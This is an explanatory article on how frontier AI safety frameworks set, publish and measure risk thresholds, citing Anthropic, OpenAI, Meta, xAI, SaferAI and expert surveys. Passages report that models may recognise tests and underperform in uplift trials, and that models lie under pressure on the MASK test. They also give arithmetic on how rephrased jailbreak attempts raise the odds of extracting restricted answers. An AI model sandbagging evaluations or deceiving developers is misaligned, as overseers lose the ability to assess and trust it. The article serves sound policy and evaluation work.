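# Publishing Risk Thresholds in Advance: What Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Disclose and What Stays Internal

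## What is a risk threshold, and what does publishing one in advance involve?

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Many of these companies also publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will assess and limit such risks. The core of most frameworks is a set of thresholds at which the company promises to add safeguards, hold back a model or stop developing it. A threshold can be a written description of what a model can do or a number, such as a score on a particular test. A company can set either kind before or after testing a model, and can publish it or keep it internal.

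The first frameworks date from late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept. The texts change often. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 from July 2026, is the ninth version since 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, whose second version dates from April 2025.

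In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set out the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies also agreed to explain how they chose these thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

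The pledge lets companies choose how to define a threshold, whether by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The main condition is that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the pledge does not specify who should be able to assess this. Companies may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should still share those details with trusted parties, including their home governments. A company could therefore keep a numerical trigger private and argue, with some justification, that it had honored the pledge.

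Most frameworks take a conditional form, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an if-then commitment. In the report's example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer strengthens its security, puts controls on deployment and monitors the model's use in real time. How far such a commitment binds a developer depends largely on how precisely the framework defines the condition.

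### The four layers

A complete if-then commitment needs a risk tolerance, a capability threshold, an evaluation threshold and a safeguard threshold. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) worked out how such parts fit together, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The following example of biological misuse illustrates all four, using invented numbers.

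The risk tolerance is the most risk a developer will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Where severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues would accept a probability attached to a described scenario. They would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as in aviation, and ask developers to do so in the meantime. They argue that a developer that states no tolerance still has one, but it is implicit in the choice of safeguards and hard for outsiders to determine. In the biological case, suppose a developer will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that its model brings about an attack killing more than 1,000 people.

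The developer can't measure a yearly probability directly from a model, so it next works out what the model would have to be able to do before the risk came near that limit. It describes this level of ability as a capability threshold, which calls for a set response when a model reaches it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold for this case at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

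A capability threshold is a description, so the developer also needs a way to measure whether a model has reached it. The evaluation threshold is a numerical result on a named test that triggers the response, or that counts as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. In this example, the developer might commission 100 questions on fixing failed laboratory procedures and treat 60 correct answers as the sign. A score well below 60 would help the developer rule out the capability. Campos and colleagues suggest using structured surveys of experts to link such scores to real danger. In their cybersecurity example, the experts would say which task a model must complete before it would add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. Some developers deliberately set the score low to get a warning before the model reaches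 the capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's framework has "alert thresholds" of this kind.

The safeguard threshold is the level of protection that the developer must demonstrate once a model has the capability. For misuse, it could be a limit on how often testers manage to jailbreak the model, which means getting round its protections to extract forbidden help. For theft, it could be a grade of security around the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model. Suppose that the developer in the example uses the jailbreak measure. How strict must it be? The invented case reduces to a line of arithmetic:

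attempts per year × added chance of success × share of attempts that get past the safeguards ≤ risk tolerance

Suppose ten people a year try to use the model for an attack on this scale, and a model scoring 60 raises each person's chance of success by one percentage point. Without safeguards, the model adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 attacks a year, a hundred times the tolerance of 0.001, so the safeguards must stop 99 in 100 attempts. If a later model raises each person's chance by five points, they must stop 998 in 1,000. If the best safeguards available stop only 95 in 100, the developer can stay within its tolerance only with a much weaker model, one that adds no more than 0.2 points.

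According to Campos and colleagues, setting any two of these three quantities determines the third. They observe that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice capability is usually the quantity left to adjust. If a developer cannot reach the safeguard threshold, it must pause development. In their example, which they label fictional, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, requires a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of cyberattacks causing economic damage on the order of $500 million below 1%. They concede that current methods can hardly establish such links. The arithmetic above has the same weakness, since nobody knows precisely the number of attempts or the added chance of success.

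Their terms differ slightly from those used here. They call the measurable signal of danger a key risk indicator and the measurable signal of protection a key control indicator, and they count capability thresholds as key risk indicators. It helps to distinguish the described ability from the score used as a proxy for it, because a company can publish the description without the score.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sorts thresholds by what they measure. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes risk thresholds, which match the risk tolerance above, and capability thresholds, which it calls an effective compromise because developers can measure capabilities more easily than risks. It also describes outcome-based thresholds, Meta's approach, which start from a catastrophic outcome and depend on whether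 the model would uniquely enable a scenario leading to it. The forum's later report on risk taxonomy adds "acceptable training or deployment thresholds", which correspond to the safeguard layer. Neither document treats the evaluation threshold as a separate type, and the earlier one lists as an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

Training-compute thresholds instead measure the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act's *Article 51*, for instance, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The Forum regards these thresholds as at best an initial filter, and the experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) widely agreed that they should not be the sole basis for judging whether a system poses unacceptable risks.

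### What makes a threshold measurable

A threshold is measurable if two people given the same test results would agree on whether the model has crossed it. That requires a named test, a scoring rule, the testing conditions, a number, and a stated consequence for reaching that number.

The invented threshold of 60 correct answers in 100 does not specify whether the model gets one try at each question or ten, with the best one counting. It also does not specify whether the model may search the web, or whether the testers use a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. These choices are part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and they can change a score substantially. Anthropic's public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as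 best-of-N, in which testers sample several answers and keep the best, and prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, but a fixed threshold means little if the effort behind the score can vary. The threshold also needs a fixed consequence, because a score of 60 might bring in new safeguards or only a further round of tests.

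*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's capability threshold for biological and chemical risk, which is that a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what they would have had anyway, a gain researchers often call "uplift". OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and sets the comparison as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. But it does not specify how much assistance is meaningful, or which test would show it. If novices in a trial completed 30% of a laboratory protocol with the model and 20% without it, one reader could call that gain meaningful and another could call it marginal. "Significantly help", in Anthropic's version, has the same gap. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance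 detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and the policy relies on developers making a strong argument for safety.

A threshold's baseline matters as much as its number. Frontier Model Forum authors contrast a fixed baseline, such as the tools of a given year, with a marginal one, which compares a model with whatever is already available. A fixed baseline keeps the standard constant but can put a careful developer at a disadvantage when rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. A marginal baseline adjusts to the market but allows what they call "risk creep". Each new model adds a little risk without crossing the threshold on its own, and the total grows. A threshold of "ten points of uplift" over the previous year's models therefore permits more absolute risk every year, even though the published number stays the same.

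### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Developers publish thresholds and test results in different documents, and the date of each matters. A safety framework is a standing policy that applies to models the company has not yet built, so it is the natural place to set a threshold in advance. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework.

Developers normally publish a system card, or model card, when they release a model. It gives the results of pre-release tests and basic facts about the model's training and limitations. It often also includes the developer's conclusion on whether the model has reached a capability threshold. Some system cards show an evaluation threshold next to the score.

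Anthropic introduced risk reports in February 2026 and publishes one every three to six months, separately from model releases. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models and certain internal ones. It assesses the overall risk that remains after safeguards and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic may redact material for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but promises to disclose that each redaction exists. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

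Companies usually publish system cards and risk reports after the tests these documents describe. A threshold that first appears in one of them gives no advance notice for the model it covers, but it can for the next model if the company commits to reusing the same test and threshold.

### Before or after the test

Suppose a system card reports a score of 58 against a threshold of 60. Those two numbers show that the model scored below the threshold, but not when the developer chose that threshold.

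If the developer had published the threshold before testing, anyone could check the earlier document. If it had set the threshold internally and revealed it only in the system card, the threshold would still be ex ante, meaning set before the model was tested, and could still constrain the company's own staff. But outsiders would have to take the company's word that the threshold came first, unless someone independent had seen the earlier record. If the developer had picked 60 after seeing 58, the decision would already have been made, so the threshold could not have constrained it. The decision might still be sound, since experts can judge a full set of results sensibly.

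A developer can set a risk threshold in advance without publishing it. Campos and colleagues want developers to set their thresholds in the planning phase, before the final training run, using forecasts of what the model will be able to do, and to revise them if testing reveals an unexpected risk. They also call for documentation and for sharing risk models with "relevant stakeholders". A developer could do much of this without publishing any evaluation thresholds.

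Publishing a policy in advance gives outsiders an original to compare with later changes, which they would not have if the policy were internal. Anthropic's first public policy, for example, named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. The company used different tasks when it ran the tests, and in October 2024 it acknowledged that an ambiguity in the policy could be read as requiring a formal update first. Anthropic considered the new tasks a stronger assessment of the same benchmark, work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and it may well have been right.

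## Why fix the number before the test, and what can be said against it?

Many changes that developers make after testing will resemble Anthropic's switch of tasks in 2024, in that outsiders will see a plausible reason for the change but can't easily tell whether it is an excuse. The case for fixing a number beforehand rests on several modest premises, some better supported by evidence than others. It doesn't depend on developers being dishonest, or on a number being more reliable than an expert's judgment.

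By the time the results of a dangerous-capability test arrive, the developer has usually paid for the training run, and it may have a launch date and rivals close behind. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk estimate acceptable in hindsight, and that choosing a limit in advance can prevent this. They are writing about limits on the probability and severity of harm, but the argument also applies to test scores. They also point out that a company that can't change the limit has more reason to change the estimate. Fixing the limit is still some progress, because outsiders can sometimes rerun a test but have no similar way to check a company's private judgment of what risk is tolerable.

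A fixed number also lets people outside the company predict what it will do and check whether it did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. It found the commitments too vague for a reader to predict a company's decisions or check whether it had kept its word, and concluded that the frameworks may serve better as tools for internal learning than for external accountability. Numbers would fix only part of this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fuller frameworks that five large developers have published sometimes lack independent audits and clear decision authority as well as quantitative thresholds. A published threshold of 50% is of little use to outsiders if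 only the company runs the test and nobody knows who has to act on the result.

Publishing a number also makes it easier to see when a company relaxes its standards, though it doesn't prevent the company from doing so. If a company raises its threshold from 50% to 70%, anyone can see the change and ask for the reason, but outsiders won't notice if it keeps the word "significant" and gradually comes to mean more by it. Stelling and colleagues make this argument for explicit risk tolerances. They add that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, observers can't easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening.

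Finally, safeguards take time to build, and an early commitment can get the work started. The best evidence is Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He believes that without the policy, the company would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's revision of its own, so he is well placed to know but not neutral. He says researchers prioritised the classifiers that screen such requests largely because of pressure from the policy, and busy people in many departments cooperated because the goal was public and had the leadership's support.

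The threshold in this case was described in words, though, so the episode supports committing early more than committing to a number. A number has the narrower benefit of letting a team track how close its models are to the threshold. If three successive models score 20%, 31% and 42% against a threshold of 50%, the next one will probably cross it, and the people building safeguards know roughly how long they have.

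Fixing a threshold in advance does not help if the score has little to do with the danger, because a company can apply an irrelevant threshold predictably and openly. Most of the objections question whether the score tracks the danger, and they are serious. But the disadvantage of having no prior rule is also larger than one might expect, and simple arithmetic shows how large.

### What changes when the rule comes afterwards

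Suppose a developer runs four independent tests for the same dangerous capability on a borderline model, and each has a 50% chance of flagging it. If the developer has decided in advance to stop after any flag, it proceeds only when all four tests fail to flag the model. The chance of that is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16, so the rule stops the model about 94% of the time.

Without a rule set in advance, the developer can rely afterwards on any test that did not flag the model. It will find one unless all four tests flagged the model, which again happens 1 time in 16, so the developer stops about 6% of the time. The model and the tests are the same as before, and nobody has falsified a result. The developer's reasons might even sound respectable, because one test nearly always has some advantage over another, such as questions closer to real laboratory work or more experienced graders.

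The same calculation works for models that are less or more worrying, and for a compromise rule that requires two flags:

| Chance that each test flags the model | Stopped if any test flags it | Stopped if at least two flag it | Stopped only if all four flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 94% | 69% | 6% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 99.6% | 66% |

The bottom row matters most for safety. Even when each test flags the model nine times in ten, a developer who is free to choose which test counts goes ahead about a third of the time. In the top row, each test flags the model only one time in ten, so the model is probably safe, but stopping at any single flag would still block it about a third of the time. After a false alarm or two, the developer will be tempted to drop the rule. Requiring two flags looks better here than either extreme, but the developer has to choose that rule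 before testing, since afterwards they will tend to choose between one, two and four flags to fit the result.

Results from real tests of the same capability are correlated, and the stronger the correlation, the smaller the gap. If all four tests always agreed, both approaches would stop the borderline model half the time.

A threshold fixed in advance can still be ambiguous, because every score has a margin of error. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model solves 46 of 100 tasks. If the tasks are a fair sample of the work that matters, the standard error is the square root of 0.46 × 0.54 / 100, or about 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 56%. The estimate is below the threshold, but the upper bound is above it. A developer that has written down only "50%" could honestly conclude either that the model crossed the threshold or that it didn't, so the rule must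 specify whether the estimate or the upper bound counts.

That choice matters a lot. With 100 tasks, the upper bound falls below 50% only at a score of 40 or less, and the lower bound rises above 50% only at 60 or more. Scores from 41 to 59 don't settle which side of 50% the true rate is on. For the upper bound around a score of 46% to fall below 50%, the developer would need about 600 tasks. Cybench, the set of cybersecurity tasks mentioned earlier, has 40, and on a test of that length the interval around 46% runs from about 31% to 61%. The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were included, not for how hard the testers tried or whether the tasks resemble a real attack.

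### How far the comparison with clinical trials goes

Medical researchers have long dealt with a version of this problem. A clinical trial can measure dozens of outcomes, and one of them is likely to look favourable by chance. Researchers who chose which outcome to report after seeing the data could pick that one, so they register the trial beforehand and name the primary outcome, the number of patients and the planned analysis. They also set stopping rules in advance, because testing repeatedly as the data come in raises the chance of a false positive. Five tests for a benefit at the usual 5% level carry about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. Under one common scheme, researchers use a stricter level of about 1.6% for each of the five tests, which brings the overall chance back to 5%.

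The comparison with the four tests above is close, because in both cases the damage comes from choosing among results that are already in. But a medical trial is usually meant to show that an effect is present, while a developer's test is usually meant to show that a capability is absent. A drug company that runs a careless trial, with missed doses and imprecise measurements, therefore tends to obscure the benefit it hopes to prove, whereas a developer that tests carelessly, with poor prompts and too few attempts, gets the low score it was hoping for.

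Non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one, are a better match. Carelessness can favour the sponsor in these trials too, so regulators expect a margin fixed in advance and closely examine how well the sponsor ran the trial. A developer that commits to a threshold but not to a level of testing effort has adopted only the easier part of this practice.

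The comparison with medicine fails in other ways too. Blood pressure means the same thing at the end of a trial as at the start, but AI models can become so good at a test that its results are less informative. Trial sponsors also lodge their plans in public registries, and in many large trials a committee independent of the sponsor examines the interim data, whereas an AI developer often designs, runs and interprets the test itself. Those medical committees usually treat a stopping boundary as strong guidance and may depart from it for good reason, so medicine offers no precedent for purely mechanical decisions.

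### Whether a score can stand for danger

Meta's first safety framework included a "do not release" threshold for models that give significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario, but gave no figure for how much uplift counts as significant. In a footnote, Meta (2025) explained that the science of evaluation was "not sufficiently robust as to provide definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Experts would assess each model instead, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment.

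The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for biology can be challenging. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), risk modellers have no direct evidence for some important quantities and have to estimate them from indirect indicators. Uplift studies, which compare people doing a task with and without AI, are among the most comprehensive of these indicators, but they take a lot of resources to design and run. Benchmarks take fewer resources and are repeatable, but they are further removed from actual harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) finds that no single test plays the role in biology that one cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack, plays in cybersecurity.

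Even so, a company has to decide, and its experts presumably find some test results alarming. Stelling and colleagues reasonably conclude, in their comments on a framework that uses "leading indicator" tests, that the company should still publish the thresholds it currently operates under.

Meta has since moved some way in this direction. The second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, repeats that Meta has no fixed set of evaluations but gives a working number. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta concludes that its cyber risk is moderate at most. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and holds back deployment until it has tested the model on harder and more realistic attacks.

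Meta uses the 75% figure only to decide when a quick test is no longer reassuring and a more demanding one has to start. It doesn't claim that danger begins at 75%. This answers much of the footnote, because a score that measures harm poorly can still be a reasonable signal to look harder. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, similarly places thresholds for general capability and "pre-hazard" thresholds ahead of those for hazardous capabilities.

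Koessler and colleagues reach a similar position, though they argue that a limit on risk itself is in principle the best basis for a decision. Such a limit directly concerns harm to society and lets a company hold cyber and biological dangers to the same standard. In practice, they say, risk is hard to estimate. There is little data from past incidents, nobody understands well why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the attackers. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. For now, they would let risk thresholds inform both steps without determining either. Crossing a risk threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to commission further tests.

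Their review of other industries also suggests that numerical limits can be used without full agreement on what they should be. They cite a survey of safety rules in which the limits regulators use for the yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that models come to do so well on them that they no longer separate a capable model from a more capable one. According to the July 2026 assessment *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, was already approaching saturation. A threshold set on that test today could mean little in a year. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, was not approaching saturation, but it was new and other companies had yet to adopt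 it.

The coding start-up Magic illustrates a problem with fixing a number in advance and a possible solution. According to the text that Stelling and colleagues reproduce, Magic promised to put a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards in place once one of its models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The best public model on its list scored 48.8% at the time, so other companies' models were likely to pass the threshold soon. Stelling and colleagues commended Magic for giving a number but found the choice of test arbitrary, because no risk model connected it to any harm. Magic had, however, said that it could raise the threshold or replace the benchmark if its board approved, after hearing from outside security and safety advisers.

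When developers announce a test, it seems sensible to also announce how they will replace it if it saturates. A saturated test mostly errs on the side of caution, since a model that scores 95% has crossed a 50% threshold and the developer can't use the test to reassure anyone. The developer could still declare the test uninformative and proceed, but a rule set in advance can forbid this until there is a harder test.

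Elicitation is more awkward, as Meta's 75% illustrates. Meta counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in any of ten attempts. Suppose a model has a 13% chance of solving each challenge in a single attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.87^10, or about 75%. The same model therefore scores 13% or 75% depending on whether it gets one attempt or ten, a detail that a careless writer might leave out of a summary.

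Meta says that when it tests a model, it may use a version trained not to refuse requests, will let the model keep working until its performance levels off or it runs out of space, and will check the transcripts for failures that would be easy to repair. No list of such methods can be complete, since somebody may find a better way of prompting the model a month after its release. One answer is to set the threshold low, as some developers already do to get an early warning. Stelling and colleagues also want thresholds to include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

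Recent system cards report that frontier models increasingly recognise tests, and according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a model that recognises an uplift trial may underperform in it. A dip in the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore reflect a failure to bring out the model's ability rather than a lack of it.

A model that hides an ability is a problem for anyone who relies on its score, whether they fix a rule in advance or form a judgement afterwards. The possibility makes a low score weaker evidence of safety. A high score is still good evidence of capability, because a model can't easily display an ability it lacks unless it has seen the answers or found a way to cheat. A developer can therefore write a rule under which crossing the threshold always triggers the response, but staying below it clears the model only if the testers have also looked for signs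 of underperformance.

The last measurement problem is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the uncertainty in a risk estimate to get the result they want. Karnofsky describes a more innocent version, in which staff who find a requirement unreasonable work hard to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. He also worries that Anthropic's policy concentrated the company's security work on protecting model weights rather than on many smaller, duller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats.

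There are partial remedies. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and splitting the estimate so that different people judge different steps of a biological attack. Meta keeps certain evaluations away from the teams that train its models. A developer can also publish the threshold but keep the test questions secret, which makes it harder to train a model for the test, though the developer must still keep the questions from its own training teams.

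### When crossing the line costs too much

Karnofsky wanted Anthropic's policy changed more because of the incentives it created than because of problems with measurement. People generally read the old policy as requiring protection against theft by state-backed attackers once a model reached one of the next capability thresholds. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development or slowing it to similar effect. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he thought it would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone. In February 2026 Anthropic recast its most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

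Karnofsky also doubts that there is a single line to draw. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models added little danger. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this gap the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. A threshold at the start of the zone stops a company before it can convince anyone else of the danger, and one at the end may come too late. The scores from 41 to 59 in the earlier example also form a small grey zone. Adding tasks to the test would shrink it, but Anthropic's trial doesn't seem to have shrunk the one Karnofsky describes.

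Karnofsky's argument is strong, but it bears more on the size of the penalty than on the precision of the trigger. The thresholds he has in mind were written descriptions, and deciding whether a model had met them took judgement, which is where pressure can have the most influence. A score of 58 against a published threshold of 50 is harder to explain away. Some of the pressure would shift to the choice of test and the effort put into it, but if the developer had published its methods, there would at least be some evidence of this.

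His evidence most directly supports a response that the company can realistically carry out. He concludes something similar, that public goals work best if they are ambitious but achievable. If crossing the threshold leads to another month of testing or a report to the board, few people have much reason to conceal it.

Mild consequences have a weakness too, because a company can accept them and carry on. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, came to view the revision more favourably than they first did, but they describe what it gave up. Under the old policy, a release without adequate safeguards would have drawn heavy public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They don't expect the same reaction when a company reports that the risk is unacceptably high and then justifies the release anyway. They add that keeping the pause, with its exemption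 for when competitors are careless, would have given companies another perverse incentive, to argue that a new model added little to the existing risk.

A critic commenting under Karnofsky's post wrote that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees other than Karnofsky had presented the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. This objection is about trust rather than design, but it applies to numerical thresholds too. A company that announces a threshold and withdraws it when it starts to constrain the company's actions may end up with less credibility than one that never announced a threshold.

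### What experts agreed on, and where they split

Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD put many of these questions to specialists in September and October 2024. For the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* they invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest to other AI researchers. Academia, government, business and civil society each supplied between a fifth and about a quarter of the respondents. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and these are some of the averages:

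| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| The limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Thresholds can be subject to Goodhart's law | 1.20 |
| Companies should disclose publicly when a model exceeds a threshold | 0.81 |
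| Thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative | 0.62 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents supported verification more strongly than quantitative thresholds. On whether thresholds should be quantitative, 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. The two answers are in slight tension, because an outsider can hardly verify a threshold without something to measure, although a clear pass-or-fail description might be enough. Respondents also disagreed about whether capability thresholds should determine when a company pauses development, with a mean of 0.50 and one of the widest spreads in the survey.

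People in the private sector were less inclined than others to agree that the limits of evaluations make capability thresholds difficult (0.67 against 1.46). Yet Meta gave this difficulty as its reason for not putting a number on uplift. People in the private sector were also less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). These differences are only suggestive, because the private-sector figures rest on a few dozen people at most, not all of whom necessarily work for frontier developers.

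The survey provides limited evidence on when to set a threshold. The researchers defined a threshold as a "predefined point", so respondents could not express a preference for a limit chosen after the test. They also did not ask directly whether thresholds were appropriate, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they were. The survey is more informative about what should happen when a model exceeds a threshold. Respondents strongly agreed that the company should examine the model further before deploying it, with a mean of 1.49. On whether exceeding a threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, the mean was zero, which the researchers attribute mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates.

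## How much numerical detail do published frameworks contain?

The experts in the 2024 survey only mildly favoured quantitative thresholds, and companies' published frameworks contain few of them. In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds for risk, which include evaluation thresholds, and none scored more than 10% on quantitative thresholds for safeguards against misuse.

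The researchers turned the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues into 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. They scored each criterion on a seven-step scale, including 0% if a company's framework never mentions the practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% if it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency. The team published all 780 scores with quotations and reasons, so readers can see where they disagree.

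Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. It would score only 39% on risk analysis, the lowest of the four groups of criteria and the one that includes thresholds, so even the leading companies are weak in this area. The researchers describe their demanding standard as aspirational.

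The study covers only frameworks, not model cards or internal practice. A company gets no credit for evaluation thresholds that it keeps in an internal document or publishes in a system card. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what companies commit to publicly in advance, but not to how carefully they test their models.

The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. xAI got 21% on risk analysis, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although xAI's numbers have drawn harsh criticism. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Three of the study's authors also worked on the framework behind the criteria.

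### What the numbers measure

Numbers are fairly common in these documents. According to Stelling and colleagues, Naver promises to test its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. NVIDIA calculates risk as likelihood times severity times observability. Amazon names its exact encryption standards, which helped it earn the top score for protecting model weights. In August 2025, xAI defined the misuse it wanted to prevent as causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

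Most of these figures describe testing schedules, security or the size of a harm, and none is a test result that would trigger a response. The study also found no company that combined the severity of a harm with a probability, so none had published a complete risk tolerance.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, came closest to a simple numerical rule. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) set two criteria for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The August 2025 version already had both limits. Stelling and colleagues' statement that no company specifies a measurable limit for safeguards therefore seems slightly too strong.

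The 1-in-20 limit is a safeguard threshold. It caps how often the model may answer a set of questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The answer rate measures how often the model's refusals and filters fail, which is fairly closely related to the danger because an attacker has to get past them. But the question set is internal, and the limit does not specify whether testers ask directly or try to jailbreak the model.

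Suppose each attempt at a restricted question has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer. Someone who tries 14 phrasings then has about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^14). If the model instead always answers the same 5% of questions, rephrasing doesn't help, but those questions could include the one that an attacker most needs answered.

The right limit also depends on how capable the model is. In the invented example of biological misuse, safeguards that stopped 95 in 100 attempts were enough only for a model that added no more than 0.2 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. xAI lists four tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, including Cybench and the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work. It gives no threshold for any of them, so a reader can't tell what level of capability the 1-in-20 limit suits.

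The MASK limit is weaker. The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model that lies 49% of the time would pass. xAI uses the result as a sign of loss-of-control risk. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, written soon after the August version, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own.

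This objection seems mostly right. Deceiving developers unprompted would matter more for loss of control than lying under pressure from a prompt. A high rate of lying would still be a reason to distrust a model's account of its own actions, but that would justify a limit well below one half.

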